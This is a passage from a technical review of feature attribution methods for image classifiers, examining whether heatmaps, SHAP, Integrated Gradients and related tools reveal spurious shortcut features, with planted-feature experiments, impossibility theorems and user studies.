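Here $f(x)$ is the class the network chooses for image $x$, $c$ is the planted feature, and $j$ is the class paired with that feature in training. If a network assigns 100 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. Because the score comes from changing the input, it does not depend on any explanation method.

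These cut-offs leave out every network in between, so the results may not apply to a real classifier that uses a shortcut only part of the time, as the network with the aeroplane padding did.

The researchers then compared heatmaps in several combinations, again by SSIM.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known feature | Spurious network on images with the feature, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the feature | The method finds the feature |
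| Unknown feature ("cause for concern") | Spurious and normal networks, both on images without the feature | Nothing looks wrong with the spurious network |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks, both on images with the feature | The normal network seems to use the feature too |
| False alarm, ideal heatmap | Normal network on images with the feature, and the ideal heatmap | The same |

As a rule of thumb, they treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated natural images usually score below 0.005. The results for the hand X-rays were:

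| Feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known feature | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown feature | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm, ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known feature | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown feature | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
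| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and the image contained it. Known-feature scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 for the knee images and from 0.71 to 0.88 for the dog images, and results for the stripes were similar. Someone who already suspected the tag and looked at tagged images would probably have seen it highlighted in the heatmaps.

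But the methods also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal heatmap for both spurious and normal networks. In the dog photographs, gradient heatmaps matched the ideal tag heatmap slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71), so a developer could have learned almost nothing from a highlighted tag about whether the network used it. The two kinds of network differed more on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for spurious networks and 0.46 for normal ones.

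Blur was much harder to find. Even on blurred images, the heatmaps of networks that relied on the blur differed greatly from the ideal one, scoring 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. But an appendix table for the hand X-rays, apparently of the same comparison, gives scores from 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference. The two tables roughly agree for the tag, so the finding about blur is less secure than the one about the tag.

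Adebayo and colleagues also tested the concept-based method TCAV. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but was poor at detecting the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. However, TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses those as candidate concepts, but it isolated the tag as its own segment in only 25% of the examples tested.

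Their last method used influence functions to rank the training images. For a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images were also tagged when the network was spurious. A standard quality measure for such rankings is how many of the top images share the test image's class. This measure improved when the network was spurious, because the planted feature occurred in only one class, so a developer who trusted the measure would have been more confident in the flawed network.

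The 2022 study did not test LIME, SHAP, LRP or Grad-CAM. He and colleagues did include LIME in a test that also covers partial reliance. They gradually trained a network to respond to a planted trigger and saved copies along the way. For each copy, they recorded the probability of the class associated with the trigger and how much of the trigger lay within the highest-scoring 10% of pixels. If an explanation is faithful, the two numbers should rise together. In one example, their correlation was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME. This is only one example, but LIME's success with the large sky and bamboo backgrounds does not guarantee that it will track a small mark equally well.

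### When nobody suspects the tag

The 2022 paper's main conclusion is that these methods are ineffective when the user does not know about the spurious feature. For heatmaps, this conclusion is based on the unknown-feature measure, which compares heatmaps from a normal network and from one that learned the spurious feature, using images without the feature. If the heatmaps look the same, they would not alert the user to the problem.

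For the tag, the heatmaps mostly did not look the same. The three methods other than guided backpropagation have nine similarity scores across the three tasks, all between 0.32 and 0.42. Seven of these count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, and the other two are just above that range. The scores for blur are lower still. Only guided backpropagation, with scores from 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag, fits the description of heatmaps that hide the flaw by staying the same.

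However, a user might not notice the flaw even when similarity is low. The engineer in the example has one network and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal networks with different random starting points may also produce different heatmaps, and without knowing how different, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the shortcut. Even an odd-looking heatmap would not point to a tag that is missing from the image. The similarity scores are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion. It may well be right, as participants in the paper's user study who had no warning did not reliably reject the spurious networks.

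Bacha and George give a more direct demonstration. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows, using sheep images with a red square in the bottom right corner. On test images without the square, the network often classified sheep as cows. For one of these errors, the Grad-CAM heatmap mainly highlighted the sheep and did not show that the network relied on the red square. A heatmap could in principle highlight the empty corner, but a viewer would still have to guess what was missing from it.

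### Tracing the flaw to the training images

The red square is visible in the training images, so Bacha and George looked for it there. Their method, training feature attribution, has two steps. It first scores each training image by how similarly that image and the test image would change the network's weights:

$$S(z, z^*) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^*)\big).$$

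Here $z$ is a training image with its label, $z^*$ is the test image with its label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error and $\theta$ is the network's weights. A small training step on $z$ should reduce the error on $z^*$ if $S$ is positive and increase it if $S$ is negative. The method then calculates the gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heatmap of the parts responsible for the image's influence.

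For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps concentrated on the square rather than the animal. The user could discover this by starting from the error, without already suspecting the red squares. In another example, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together, with the dog highlighted.

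The researchers tested their heatmaps on 1,000 pairs, each made up of a new training image and a test image. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels reduced the error on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically significant at 70%.

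The method needs the training data, which someone who receives a finished network may not have. It also helps to have a misclassified image without the shortcut, and held-out data from the same source may contain few of those. In the red square experiment, as Bacha and George put the square on more of the sheep images, the network relied on it more and the square's scores rose, as they should with a faithful method. But they do not report results for a network trained on equally many red squares on sheep and cows, so a bright red square might stand out in a heatmap even when the network has no reason to use it.

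### Conspicuous or informative

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that possibility for several common methods. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained networks under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it was on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks.

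The networks trained with the informative watermark learned to rely on it. Given a random dog and a random cat, they ranked the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time when the test photographs had the same bias as the training photographs, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on photographs of dogs and cats. The other networks showed no comparable drop.

For each heatmap, the researchers calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

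$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermark area}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}.$$

Each test photograph was analyzed with and without the watermark. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, RIW, the relative importance they assign to the watermark, should be highest for networks that learned to use it. Instead, RIW was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, regardless of the training data. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. RIW was highest for networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detecting filter, which does not involve a network, also picked out the watermark.

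A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with the brightness of the whole picture as the planted feature. In the biased training set, half of the animal pictures were darkened and half of the vehicle pictures were brightened. Four of the five methods gave the brightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. For a network that had learned to treat darkness as a sign of an animal, they should have given the channel more importance in darkened pictures too. Only Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, behaved correctly, giving brightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for the networks trained on the biased set.

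Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mostly on how conspicuous a feature is in the test image. One objection is that they test whether a feature is informative about the label rather than whether it influences the model. A network trained on images with watermarks on half of the cats and half of the dogs may have learned to subtract the watermark from the fur underneath. The watermark would then affect the calculation without being a shortcut, and a faithful heatmap might highlight it. A watermark can also disturb a network that was trained without any. Clark and colleagues also used the absolute values of the attributions, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against "dog".

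This objection cannot explain what happened when the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule, adding the watermark lowered the importance assigned to the watermarked area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients mostly did the same. The formulas may explain this. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the pixel's distance from a baseline value, which is usually zero, and the epsilon rule often amounts to multiplying the gradient by the pixel value. A bright watermark therefore gets a large multiplier under the usual code and a small one under the reversed code. Deconvolution and LRP's alpha-beta rule still raised the area's importance, perhaps because they respond more to the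 watermark's edges.

The same tendency might help explain why the heatmaps in the 2022 study missed the blur, which removes edges, and marked tags that the network ignored. But Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with default settings and did not test LIME or Grad-CAM.

They are also a reason to re-examine earlier successes, including the source tag on the horse photographs. The evidence in that case is stronger than in most, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the pictures. LRP also highlighted the tag for only one of their two classifiers, which would not happen if it highlighted the tag just for being conspicuous. Cases that rest only on a highlighted mark are much more doubtful.

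### Summarising heatmaps by region

If a single heatmap is unreliable, a consistent difference over many images may still be informative. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use software to divide each picture into named parts, such as "eyes" or "mane". They then average the heatmap over each part,

$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{|M_k|} \sum_{p \in M_k} A_p,$$

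where $M_k$ is the set of pixels in part $k$ and $A_p$ is the attribution to pixel $p$. They rank the parts by the size of this average and combine the rankings from many pictures into one table. A watermark counts as the same part wherever it appears. SpRAy, which groups heatmaps by position, would probably put watermarks in different corners into different groups.

To test this, they placed watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. They varied the share of zebra photographs with a watermark and explained each network with LRP. The watermark stood out in the table once about 15% of the zebra photographs had one. At 25%, its average rank among the 12 parts was about 2.3, although accuracy with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. As the share rose further, the average rank approached 1.5 and the gap in accuracy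 reached 50 points.

The watermark's rank therefore depended on what the network had learned, which is some evidence that conspicuousness alone doesn't explain the results. But Hinns and Martens had themselves replaced "neck" with "watermark" on the list of parts, and someone who didn't suspect a watermark might never have seen it in the ranking. Anyone who already suspected it could have added the watermark to the horse photographs and counted how many the network then classified as zebras.

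Some shortcuts don't correspond to any part of an image that a person could name. For example, a network can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan when a doctor cannot. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts with the same three models that Achara, Manickam and colleagues later used: the classifier, an attribute model and a reference classifier. In one experiment, they planted a link between hair colour and gender. Of 10,000 training photographs of faces, all but 50 showed blond women or men who were not blond. They planted similar links between sex and disease in chest X-rays and brain scans.

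The classifier and the attribute model agreed on the important regions much more than the reference classifier could explain, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The ranking followed the strength of the shortcut, since the correlation fell towards zero for the chest X-rays and became negative for the faces as the researchers added more exceptions to the planted link.

The same study also shows that finding an attribute inside a network does not reveal how much the network relies on it. A simple model predicted gender from the biased face classifier's internal values with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.972 for the classifier trained on balanced data, although that classifier did much better on its worst group of photographs. Both networks contained information about gender, but only the biased one seems to have relied on it heavily.

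Ibarra and colleagues do not need a labelled attribute in their experiments with spikes in time series. For every point in time $t$ they average the gradient of the network's error over all training sequences in class $c$ and take its absolute value, $\delta_{t,c}$. They then calculate what share of the total belongs to the single largest point:

$$\mathrm{SAG}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}.$$

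A high value means that one moment dominates the whole class. A threshold of 0.15 identified the class with the spike in 19 of the 24 datasets where the spike had clearly done harm, with no false alarms on the original data. In the altered datasets, however, 4 of the 24 classes without a spike also exceeded the threshold. The highest value in the original data was 0.146, so the absence of false alarms there may be partly due to the choice of threshold. The planted spike was always at the same point in the sequence. In photographs, a tag can appear in any corner, so averaging the gradients pixel by pixel would spread out its signal.

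## What has been proved about feature attributions

The experiments with planted features tested particular methods on particular networks, so a better method might still avoid the same failures. A mathematical proof can cover every method that has certain properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, last revised 2024) gives one that applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It proves that, for questions about how a model's output responds to small changes in one feature of one input, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

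### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. As with Integrated Gradients, completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. Here the baseline can be a distribution $\mu$ of reference inputs, such as the training set, and the difference is from its average output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

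The symbol $\phi_j$ stands for the attribution to feature $j$.

Linearity, as the theorem uses the word, concerns models that add up separate contributions from their features, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. A linear method gives feature $j$ the same attribution as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. For such models, the two properties together determine every attribution:

$$\phi_j(f, x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

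Completeness means that the explanation accounts for the whole difference in output, and linearity keeps one feature's effect out of another feature's score. But the formula averages over the entire baseline, so the attribution still depends on the model's outputs for inputs very different from $x$.

### An example with one feature

Suppose a model has a single input $s$, such as the brightness of a photograph's background. The baseline is uniform from −1 to 1, and the input to explain is $s = 0$. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal $f(0)$ minus the average output over the baseline.

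| Model | $f(0)$ | Average output | Attribution | Do small changes in $s$ affect the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(s) = s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| $f(s) = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 within 0.2 of the input, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| $s$ within 0.2 of the input, $s - 1$ elsewhere | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

An attribution of 0 does not show that a model ignores brightness, because $f(s) = 0$ and $f(s) = s$ both receive it and only the first ignores brightness. An attribution of 0.8 is no more helpful, because only one of the two models that receive it responds to small changes.

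The value 0.8 is not a miscalculation. The model that equals 1 near the input does depend on brightness, since a change of more than 0.2 takes its output from 1 to 0. The attribution correctly measures how far the output at this input lies above the average, and it misleads only someone who reads it as an answer about small changes. Comparing several complete methods would not reveal the mistake, because they must all return the same number. (Integrated Gradients needs a model without sudden jumps, but replacing the jumps with steep slopes barely alters the values.)

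### From the example to the theorem

To state the general result, Bilodeau and colleagues consider any rule that turns attributions into a yes-or-no answer. The question might be whether small changes in feature $j$ affect the output. The rule may involve chance, so it answers "yes" with some probability. Its guaranteed sensitivity is its lowest probability of saying "yes" for any model that does respond, and its guaranteed specificity is its lowest probability of saying "no" for any model that does not:

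$$\mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \text{ responds}} \Pr[\text{yes} \mid \phi(f,x)], \qquad \mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \text{ does not}} \Pr[\text{no} \mid \phi(f,x)].$$

A person who ignores the explanation and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any other rate of guessing also gives a total of 1. The theorem states that for a complete and linear method, every rule satisfies

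$$\mathrm{Sens} + \mathrm{Spec} \le 1.$$

The result rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must give some weight to feature values outside the small neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour can change far from the input without changing nearby. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

The proof builds two models that the rule cannot tell apart:

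1. Take two models that are sums of one-feature functions and differ only in how they treat feature $j$. Near the input, one responds to it and the other does not.
2. Keep both models fixed near the input, and raise or lower the output of one of them further away. If a share $q$ of the baseline lies out there, raising the output by $c$ lowers the attribution to feature $j$ by $cq$.
3. Choose $c$ so that both models receive the same attributions.
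4. The rule now says "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

The last two models in the table are such a pair. Lowering $f(s) = s$ by 1 over the outer 80% of the range raises its attribution from 0 to 0.8.

The same construction works for other local questions, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to finding spurious features and to algorithmic recourse, which means advising people what to change to get a different decision, for example on a loan.

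The theorem is about what follows when an attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients both are. Later accounts sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time.

This result does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. In the example, the gradient is 1 for $f(s) = s$ and 0 for $f(s) = 0$, so it distinguishes the two models. However, a model can be flat at the input and steep right beside it, so the gradient also gives no general guarantee about how the model responds to changes of any fixed size.

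### Results on trained networks

The models in the proof were constructed only for that purpose, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, explained 20 examples each, and measured how well the attributions could be used to answer questions about the networks' behaviour.

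On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. This fits the theory, because those first three methods mainly use the model's output at or near the input. On the images, all the methods performed close to chance.

The image results have limited relevance to shortcuts because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature. A snowy background covers thousands of pixels, and a network can rely on the snow even if no single pixel makes a noticeable difference. A heatmap could therefore be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still highlight the right region. In the experiments with planted features, for instance, several methods highlighted a text tag when the network relied on it.

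Bilodeau and colleagues extend the proof to groups of features, so attributions to larger units such as superpixels have no guarantee either. How often those attributions fail on real networks is a separate, empirical question.

### Querying the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and then run the model on inputs altered to test it. For example, to find out whether small changes in a feature affect a prediction, you could make small random changes to that feature and count how often the prediction changes.

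This can work without any assumption about the model, because the test uses only the model's predictions on randomly chosen permitted changes. If at least 5% of the permitted changes would alter the prediction, the chance that $n$ random changes miss all of them is at most $0.95^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 59$. So if none of 59 random changes alters the prediction, you can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the permitted changes would.

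The number of evaluations needed grows with the number of features and the precision required. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a bound on how many are enough, which for ten pixels is about 20,000. That is feasible with a fast network, but at the same 2,000 evaluations per pixel, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 100 million. Testing a particular suspicion, such as that the classifier relies on a tag in one corner, takes far fewer. Without a suspicion to test, a user has to decide where to look first, and a heatmap may still be useful for that.

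### Is the worst case typical?

A guarantee must hold for every model in the class, so a single counterexample rules it out. A rule could give the right answer for 99% of the classifiers people train and still have no guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but averaging over models requires an assumption about which models are likely, and nobody knows the right assumption for trained networks.

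Some practitioners find the methods more dependable than the theory suggests. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, warns against "explainability nihilism". In Molnar's experience, ranking features, plotting their effects and explaining single predictions with SHAP usually gave a coherent picture of a model, though Molnar calls these examples anecdotal. Sarpong and Commey cite a less encouraging comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even strong agreement would not show that the explanations were right, because methods with the same weakness can give the same misleading answer.

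Another reply is that people looking for shortcuts often care about large changes, such as the snow disappearing, rather than small ones, such as the snow getting slightly darker. If a model has one feature, "snow" or "no snow", and the baseline is "no snow", the attribution is exactly the effect of removing the snow. The attribution no longer equals that effect once features can stand in for each other. In the earlier example with two patches of snow, each patch had a Shapley value of 0.4, although removing either one alone changed nothing.

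### Moving the baseline closer

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) responds directly to the impossibility theorem by leaving out distant inputs, which may be the source of the problem. It keeps the Shapley formula but fills in missing features with random values close to the input. It also replaces the average output with the variance of the output, so a feature is important if fixing its value makes nearby outputs vary less.

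In the one-feature example, perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.05 give a variance of 0.0025 for $f(s) = s$, 0 for $f(s) = 0$, and about 0.00006 for the model that equals 1 within 0.2 of the input. The method therefore separates the models that SHAP does not distinguish. But $f(s) = -s$ gets the same value as $f(s) = s$, so a user could not tell whether snow counted for or against "wolf".

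Gajewski and colleagues demonstrate the problem with SHAP on artificial data about three groups of patients. They changed the formula for the outcome in one group, then explained the outcome for a patient at the centre of another group, where the formula stayed the same. SHAP's attribution to one of the two features switched from positive to negative, while the attributions from VARSHAP and LIME changed much less. In another test, on $|x_1 + x_2|$ with an irrelevant third feature, LIME gave that feature substantial importance, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none.

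VARSHAP also had the best average rank in a benchmark on small datasets, at 3.39, compared with 3.74 for Kernel SHAP and 5.51 or worse for versions of LIME. Its lead came from measures of stability and conciseness. Kernel SHAP ranked first on three of the six measures of faithfulness, and a version of LIME ranked first on the other three, so the benchmark does not establish that VARSHAP is more faithful.

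### Assumptions about the model

Attributions become more reliable if the user knows that the model is simple. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how simple it has to be. They start with the set of models the user considers possible. The prediction for one input rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a pattern of outputs that the prediction alone allows.

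This requirement is weak, since excluding a pattern in one tiny region is enough to meet it. Even so, gradients do not meet it if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP does not meet it if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP fails because its values depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for inputs that share a feature value with $x$. A deep enough tree can match any outputs on a finite sample using regions too small to contain inputs that share a feature value with $x$. Its outputs elsewhere can then be whatever produces the required SHAP values.

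Limiting a tree's depth removes this freedom. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so matching a large enough sample leaves none for adjusting the explanation, and SHAP is then informative. For gradients to be informative, there must be a limit on how fast the slope can change as well as on how steep the function can be, so that the slope at $x$ restricts the outputs around it.

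Günther and colleagues prove that, in the rich model classes, if one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative, then any finite number of them is too. This result depends on their strict standard, under which a user may rule out a model only when certain. They leave open what users could conclude with high probability from many explanations, which is closer to how people use explanations. Their theorems cover only tabular data.

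An explanation that guarantees something about a whole region can be informative even for arbitrarily deep trees. One example is an "anchor" with no exceptions, a rule such as "every input with these two features in these ranges gets the same label". A rule that is right only 95% of the time doesn't give this guarantee, because the exceptions could be anywhere in the region.

Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a heuristic for exploring data or debugging, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm, but not where people need to rely on them, as in a legal dispute. When debugging, an engineer can check a highlighted tag by editing it out, but a patient or loan applicant usually cannot run such a check. The limits apply even when whoever supplies the explanation is honest, and a model's builder can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

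Smoothness helps complete methods too. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods that are complete and linear, give zero to features the model never uses, and change only moderately when the model changes slightly. For a smooth model with inputs between 0 and 1 and a baseline $x'$, they prove that

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert \le \frac{L_x\, d\, M}{2}.$$

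Here $\odot$ is feature-by-feature multiplication, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, $d$ is the number of features, and $L_x$ measures how strongly the attributions react to changes in the model. If the curvature is small, every such method must give nearly the same result as multiplying the gradient by the distance from the baseline, so the attributions reflect local behaviour. But the bound grows with the number of features, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has about 150,000, so the curvature would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

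Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity. In the simplest version of their alternative, a feature's attribution is the average output with that feature held fixed while the others vary. This does not solve the problem of local questions, because with a single feature the average is just the output, so $f(s) = s$ and $f(s) = 0$ both still get an attribution of 0 at $s = 0$.

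### When a score of zero means "unused"

Data scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a whole dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Someone checking for shortcuts might also treat a small average as evidence that the model ignores a suspicious feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that a model can depend on a feature even if the feature's SHAP value is zero for every record.

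In a small example, the data contain only three kinds of record, but the model also returns an output for combinations that never occur.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Share of data | Output | SHAP, feature 1 | SHAP, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 25% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | none | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | none | −3 | −2 | −1 |
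| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals feature 1 for every real record, yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and the whole attribution goes to feature 2. These SHAP values are of the common kind that fills in missing features independently, so the model is run on combinations that do not occur in the data. For the record with both features equal to 1, revealing feature 1 first changes the average output from 0 to −1, because half of the filled-in copies now have a combination that is absent from the data and has output −3. Revealing feature 1 second changes the average output from 0 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

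Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the unusual combinations appear among the records to be explained. In the example, this raises the average absolute value for feature 1 from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero for all these combinations only if the model ignores the feature on all of them. A small average after shuffling also guarantees that dropping the feature would have little effect. This guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP even when it approximates the true Shapley values badly.

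The result shows how an extra condition can make an explanation reliable, but only in one direction. A large average after shuffling does not prove that the feature matters for real records, because it may come entirely from combinations of values that never occur. Shuffling makes sense for a table with a column for the hospital or the scanner, but shuffling the individual pixels of photographs would mostly produce noise.

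### When a score above zero does not mean "shortcut"

An attribution can be faithful and still wrongly suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, as with a network that subtracts a watermark from the fur underneath. Suppose a classifier has to judge how light an animal's fur is. The brightness of the animal is $x_1 = \text{fur} + \text{light}$, and the brightness of the background is $x_2 = \text{light}$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the fur's lightness exactly by using the background to correct for the lighting. The gradient for the background is −1, equal in magnitude to the one for the animal, although the background alone does not predict the answer.

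Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* brings together proofs that gradients, LRP, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give importance to suppressors.

When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the features can then be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking stable but leaves correlated features tied.

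## Whether explanations help people notice the flaw

People can miss a classifier's flaw even when a heatmap highlights the spurious feature. In the 2016 wolf experiment, many more participants mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but the experiment had no control group. Some later studies with control groups and many more participants found large benefits from explanations, while others found none.

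### Predicting the classifier's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) measured how well people understood a classifier by asking them to predict its output. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 723 of them passed the checks for one of three tasks. One task was a new version of the wolf experiment, in which an Inception network used the background to classify huskies and wolves.

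In each of their three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's output and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the output for seven new photographs without heatmaps, and could look back at the five examples. The researchers left heatmaps out of the test because a heatmap can give away the answer. If a method drew a different symbol for each class, people could predict every output without learning anything about the classifier.

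The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs that participants saw, so someone who just named the animal would score about 50%. Each group had about 30 people. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw uninformative heatmaps, which were computed without the classifier and marked whatever tends to catch the eye. This control group shows whether people do better merely because a heatmap makes them look more carefully.

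The researchers summarised the results in a utility score:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr\big[\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big]}{\Pr\big[\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big]}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new photograph $x$. The numerator is the accuracy of people who studied $K$ examples with explanations, and the denominator is the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without them. The overall score combines the three sessions and is close to the ratio of the average accuracies. For the husky and wolf task, the results were:

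| Participants saw | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Uninformative maps | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
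| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

Only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heatmaps. Grad-CAM's benefit was large and appeared after only five examples. People without heatmaps were still at 63% in the last session, although the many errors should have made the role of the background easier to spot.

Colin and colleagues infer from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is thin because the gap was small and uninformative maps scored 1.02 in another of their tasks. But the uninformative maps clearly did not help, so the gain from Grad-CAM probably came from what its heatmaps showed rather than from participants paying more attention.

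### Leaves and foxes

In the second task, participants had to predict how a network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, with utility scores between 1.11 and 1.13, although plain gradients had been among the least useful methods in the wolf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that the speckled heatmaps from plain gradients suit fine details, such as the veins of a leaf, while Grad-CAM's blurry ones suit large areas, such as a snowy background. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut does not know its size, so they may need to try both kinds of heatmap.

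The third task used an ordinary ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods did better than showing no heatmaps, with utility scores from 0.90 to 1.00. This task is the closest of the three to real debugging, because nobody had planted the cause of the errors. But the errors may have followed no simple rule, in which case people could not have learned to predict them from any explanation.

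Colin and colleagues suggest another reason: a heatmap shows where to look but not what matters there. If the heatmaps for both foxes highlight the ears, a viewer cannot tell whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped. This fits the explanation, but the three tasks also differ in many other ways.

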